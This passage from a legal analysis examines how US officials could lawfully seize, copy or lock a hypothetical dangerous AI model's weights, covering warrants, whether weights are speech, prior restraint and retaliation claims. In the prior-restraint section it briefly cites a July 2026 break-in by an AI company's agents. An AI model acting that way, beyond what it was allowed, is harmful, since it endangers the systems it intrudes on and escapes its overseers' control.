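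A regulator might not be able to use Rule 41, because the rule covers evidence of a crime, property used to commit one and items that are illegal to possess. If failing to report a capability is only a civil violation, Congress would have to create a separate warrant for AI models. Under the Sanders-Casar ban, possessing Tern could itself be a crime, so an ordinary warrant would probably be enough.

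The warrant also has to be specific. In *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004), the Supreme Court held a warrant invalid because it did not list the weapons federal agents were looking for, although their application did. A warrant for "the AI model Tern" would leave officers to decide whether it covered compressed copies, old checkpoints or a second model trained on Tern's answers. A better warrant would identify the weights by file name, or by hash if an insider could supply it, and state whether it covered altered versions. "All training materials" would probably be too broad in Northmere's case, because the dispute is about one test. The judge could limit the warrant to the test log and the checkpoints saved around the time of the test.

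### Whether copying is a seizure

The Supreme Court defines a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. If officers copy Tern's weights, Northmere still has them, so the government could argue that the copying is not a seizure.

The government would cite *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) to argue that copying model weights is not a seizure. Police entered a flat after someone had fired a bullet through its floor, and an officer noticed stereo equipment that looked too expensive for the place. He moved a turntable to read its serial number and wrote the number down. The Court held that moving the turntable was a search, but that writing down the number was not a seizure, because it did not interfere with anyone's possession. A federal judge in Seattle reasoned similarly in 2001, after FBI agents had downloaded a hacker's files from computers in Russia without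 a warrant.

Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer searches, once agreed that copying was not a seizure but changed his mind in a 2010 article. He argues that police seize things partly to preserve evidence until they are ready to examine it, and that copying a file nobody has read yet does the same. By contrast, writing down a number that an officer has already seen only helps the officer remember it. On Kerr's view, officers would seize Tern as soon as they copied it, even if nobody ever ran the copy.

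The best-known case on keeping copies is *United States v. Ganias*. In 2003, Army investigators with a warrant copied the hard drives of Stavros Ganias, an accountant, to look for evidence against two of his clients. They kept his unrelated files too, and in 2006 the government got a second warrant to search them for evidence that Ganias had evaded tax. A panel of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for him in 2014, holding that keeping the unrelated files for so long was an unreasonable seizure because he had lost exclusive control of them. The full court reheard the case and in 2016 upheld his conviction because the investigators had acted in good faith, without deciding whether they had violated the Fourth Amendment.

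Kerr's view suits weights better than the *Hicks* rule does, because much of Tern's value depends on nobody else having it, whereas a turntable is worth the same after a police officer writes down its serial number. But the dispute will often make little difference, because entering a data centre or logging in to Northmere's storage is a search, and officers normally need a warrant for that.

Whether copying counts as a seizure matters more when someone other than the government does the copying. Federal law lets officials require a cloud company to preserve a customer's files for 90 days, and to extend this for another 90, without asking a judge. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that preserving a man's account data this way was not a seizure, since he could still use his accounts. That court covers Oregon, so officials could probably have the cloud company there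 preserve a copy of Tern while they prepared their case. They would still need a warrant or some other legal process to get the copy.

A copy of the weights held by an Irish subsidiary has less protection under the US Constitution than a copy held in the United States. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A court might treat the subsidiary's property the same way, although Irish and European law would still apply.

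### Users' conversations

Northmere's servers also hold users' conversations with Tern, which may cover medical problems, business plans and confessions. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, held in 2010 that police need a warrant to get the contents of someone's emails from their provider. The same reasoning probably applies to chatbot conversations.

Even a warrant limited to certain Northmere files could expose the company's other files to use by investigators. Under the "plain view" rule, officers who find evidence of another crime during a lawful search can usually use it. In the baseball drug-testing case, agents had a warrant for the records of ten players but looked through the results of hundreds. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the government, and several of its judges recommended that investigators stop relying on the plain view rule in digital searches and have separate staff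 sort the files.

The simplest safeguard for Tern is to leave the conversations out of the warrant, because the weights and test log are enough to show what the model can do. If the agency also needed to know whether anyone had used Tern to attack a power grid, staff with no other role in the case could run searches that the judge had approved and pass on only the matches.

### Acting without a warrant

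A law that lets officials take property does not automatically let them enter a building to get it. In *G.M. Leasing Corp. v. United States* (1977), tax agents acting without a warrant seized a company's cars from streets and other open places, then broke into its office and took its records. The Supreme Court allowed the seizure of the cars but not the entry into the office. Officers might be able to take a drive containing Tern from a courier in the street, but they would normally need a warrant to collect the same file from the Ohio data centre.

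Courts make an exception to the warrant requirement for urgent circumstances, such as when evidence is about to be destroyed. The agents in *G.M. Leasing* could not use it because they took the records two days after first visiting the office. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court allowed police to keep a man out of his home for about two hours while an officer got a warrant, because they had good reason to think he would destroy some marijuana. A short freeze on Tern would be similar if an engineer had started sending the weights abroad, but officials would have to apply for the warrant quickly. In 2009, another appeals court held that waiting 21 days to seek a warrant for a seized hard drive was unreasonable.

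The government can also inspect some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, if a statute limits the inspections clearly enough to take a warrant's place. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels. The case for adding AI development is stronger because advanced models may be more dangerous, but AI development has no comparable history of close regulation. A permit system like the one proposed by the Center for AI Policy would strengthen the government's argument. Even then, the power to inspect Northmere's servers would not necessarily include the power to seize the weights.

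*Patel* would also affect demands for information. Los Angeles made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest lists on the spot. The Court held that owners must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they face a penalty. S. 2938 would fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying, so a developer contesting a demand for its weights could argue that the fines should not start until a judge had considered its objection.

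If officials broke these rules, Northmere could usually keep the resulting evidence out of a criminal trial or a forfeiture case. Courts have been less willing to exclude evidence from other civil cases. If the agency copied Tern unlawfully, it might therefore still be able to use the copy as evidence to justify keeping it, unless Congress provided otherwise.

### Whether weights are speech

The argument that weights are speech starts with computer code. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and putting it on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on his source code, the version of a program that people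 write and read. The ruling is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

The Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption code online. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The decision is still binding in Ohio.

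Weights differ from source code in ways that help the government. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the weights, because engineers write and discuss algorithms but don't discuss a trillion parameters individually. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) offers this analysis as a starting point because the subject was outside the supervising team's expertise. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) similarly describes weights as mainly instructions to a machine.

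Some scholars add that nobody wrote the model's answers either. Salib argues that speech is protected only if it has a protected speaker, but that AI outputs get some weaker protection because, like loudspeakers, they help people to speak and listen. Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026) summarises a newer paper in which Alexander Tsesis argues that language models lack the intention, reason and consciousness of human speakers.

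An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies on Americans' right to receive information from any source and on developers' right to make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. The Supreme Court recognised social media companies' editorial rights in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether those rights would cover decisions a company had handed over to an AI.

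The functional view is probably right about the weights file itself, because no one could learn Northmere's opinions by reading a trillion numbers. Barthold's argument is stronger when officials shut down a running model, because millions of people lose access to information they chose to ask for. Northmere would also have trouble claiming both free speech and compensation. To win compensation, it would argue that the weights are a secret nobody else may see, which is hard to reconcile with calling them a message. A developer about to publish its weights would have a stronger free speech claim, but it would find compensation harder to win.

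Training materials have a stronger claim to protection as speech than weights do. They include code that engineers wrote, copies of books and sometimes a document setting out the values a developer wants its model to have. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the content of such documents raises First Amendment problems. Officials who took all of Northmere's training materials could therefore face a free speech claim even if a court decided that weights were not speech.

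In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Including these protections in a seizure law is sensible too, because a court might otherwise strike the law down during an emergency.

### How closely a court would examine the law

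Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate them. A law that targets particular ideas must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that regulates speech for other reasons must pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted the program's function rather than the ideas it expressed.

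A law against models that can break into power grids also appears to regulate function rather than speech. The government could cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court assumed the First Amendment applied but upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about the collection of Americans' data. A law against models that give political advice or spread propaganda would be much harder to defend.

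Courts could also uphold some rules aimed at speech. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let Congress ban training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were planning an imminent attack.

### Seizing books and films

The Supreme Court developed special rules for seizing expressive material in cases about obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. In *Marcus v. Search Warrant* (1961), police in Kansas City took about 11,000 copies of 280 publications from a distributor and several newsstands. A judge later found that only 100 of the 280 were obscene. The Court held the seizures unlawful because the warrants let officers decide for themselves what to take.

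In *A Quantity of Copies of Books v. Kansas* (1964), a judge looked at seven novels before officers seized 1,715 copies of 31 titles. The Supreme Court still found the seizure unconstitutional because the seller had no chance to argue that the books were lawful before officers took them all out of circulation.

The rule is less strict for a single copy. In *Heller v. New York* (1973), a judge watched a film in a cinema, then signed a warrant for the print. The Court upheld the seizure because the police wanted the print as evidence and the owner could get a prompt hearing. It added that if the cinema had no other print, it should be allowed to copy the seized one and keep showing the film until the hearing. *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989) also distinguished seizing a single copy from taking a work out of circulation. Officials had padlocked adult bookshops and removed their contents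 before trial, and the Court held that probable cause was not enough to remove books from circulation entirely.

If weights are speech, *Heller* would allow officers to copy Tern for testing, as long as Northmere could keep running its own copy. Taking every copy would be more like seizing the entire stock of the bookshops. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike an obscene book, could attack a power grid before the hearing.

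### The Freedman safeguards

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required cinemas to get approval from state censors before showing a film. It held that a system of advance approval needs three safeguards:

1. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is not protected speech.
2. Any restraint before the court rules must be short and must only preserve the status quo.
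3. The court must decide promptly.

Six years after *Freedman*, the Court applied its safeguards to pictures that customs had seized as obscene. Officials had to start a case within 14 days, and the court had to finish it within 60. Mark and Scher note that a licensing system that ignores the content of speech does not need these safeguards. They think a system that licensed the release of AI models could be constitutional if it had clear standards and prompt review. If they are right, Duffield goes too far in calling the Center for AI Policy's whole draft "abjectly unconstitutional".

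The table shows how a seizure law might have to change if a court decided that weights were speech and that the law needed these safeguards.

| Feature of the law | If weights are not speech | If weights are speech |
|---|---|---|
| Copying one set as evidence | A warrant based on probable cause | The same, with Northmere free to run its own copy |
| Locking every copy | A secret court order, then a hearing | A hearing first, or a very short freeze until one |
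| Who must go to court | Congress could leave it to the company | The government |
| If the court misses its deadline | Congress could let the lock continue for a while | The lock should end |
| Permanent custody or deletion | Proof to the standard Congress chooses | A final ruling after both sides have argued, on strong evidence |

The AI Kill Switch Act would fail on several of these points because it leaves it to the company to go to court and sets no deadline for the judges. A law with a 48-hour review and a full hearing within seven days would easily meet the time limits that the Court set for customs.

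The status quo is harder to preserve when a model like Tern already has customers. Maryland's censors reviewed films before they opened, so a short delay left things as they were. For Tern, preserving the status quo might mean letting it keep answering customers' questions while officials blocked anyone from copying, changing or deleting the weights. If Tern were attacking a grid, the government could reply that it was stopping conduct, not speech. The Court accepted a similar argument in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), when it let New York close an adult bookshop because people were using the premises for prostitution.

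### Dangerous technical information

A government that wants to stop publication altogether must meet a much higher standard. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the court case most comparable to one about a dangerous AI model. The *Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it could help a country develop one sooner. He recognized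 that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but ordered it not to publish because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

The decision formula for seizures rests on roughly this reasoning, that a huge possible harm justifies action even at a low probability. The reasoning also makes the case a controversial precedent, because almost any restraint looks reasonable if the imagined disaster is large enough. No higher court reviewed the order. After about six months, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published its article.

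Tern may be more dangerous than the article in one respect. A reader of the article still needed uranium, plutonium and a weapons programme to build a bomb, whereas someone with Tern's weights needs only computing power to start an attack. But the government had already tested hydrogen bombs and knew what they did. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet been shown capable of comparable destruction, and doubted that speculative risks could justify a classic prior restraint. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents gives the government better evidence of AI's dangers than it had in 2025, though still far less than a bomb test provides.

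The government also had a specific statute in the *Progressive* case, and it has none for model weights. If Northmere announced plans to publish Tern next week, a judge would be more likely to block the release under a law that named the dangerous capability and required proof that the model had it. Like Judge Warren's order, this one would become useless once someone else released an equally capable model.

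### Punishing a company for its views

A seizure that satisfies every other rule is still unlawful if officials ordered it because they disliked what the company said. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took seriously harmful action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the government can win if it proves it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech.

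The two courts in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic disagreed about the cause. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin found little remaining support for the government's reasons. The Pentagon had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after deployment. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hidden. The only reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which officials linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

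Judge Lin also found the timing hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, because the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary told Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Nothing in the record showed which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Judge Lin had reached a similar view in March, writing in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that punishing the company for bringing public scrutiny to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

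The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. The majority thought Hegseth's angry post was mainly about that refusal, although it also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Judge Henderson, who dissented, did not reach the First Amendment question.

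The timeline is good evidence that advocacy alone did not provoke the Pentagon, but it does not rule out anger at Anthropic for taking the argument to the press. The courts also reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a contract dispute can explain. Judge Lin also considered an announcement that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence, which a dispute over military use explains much less well.

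The majority's reasoning depends on separating what Anthropic said from what it refused to allow. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are protected speech. If they are, a company could claim retaliation for refusing to allow a use.

Suppose Northmere's chief executive had criticised the president a week before officials seized Tern. The government would need to justify the seizure with evidence about the model, preferably from before the criticism. It could not defend the seizure as a choice of supplier, because Northmere was not asking it to buy anything. If three competitors' models had done equally well in the same hacking test and officials had left them alone, a judge would have good reason to suspect the government's motive.

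A low standard of proof could make retaliation harder to challenge. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that probable cause usually defeats a claim of retaliatory arrest, but not when police normally don't arrest people for the same conduct. If courts applied that rule to seizures of AI models, a leaked page that established probable cause might protect officials who had acted mainly out of spite.

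Northmere might also prove retaliation even though its model, Tern, is dangerous. Returning Tern could then put a power grid at risk, but letting the agency keep it would reward the abuse. A better order would transfer Tern from the officials who acted unlawfully to a neutral custodian for a few days and let a different agency decide whether to bring a new case based only on the test results.
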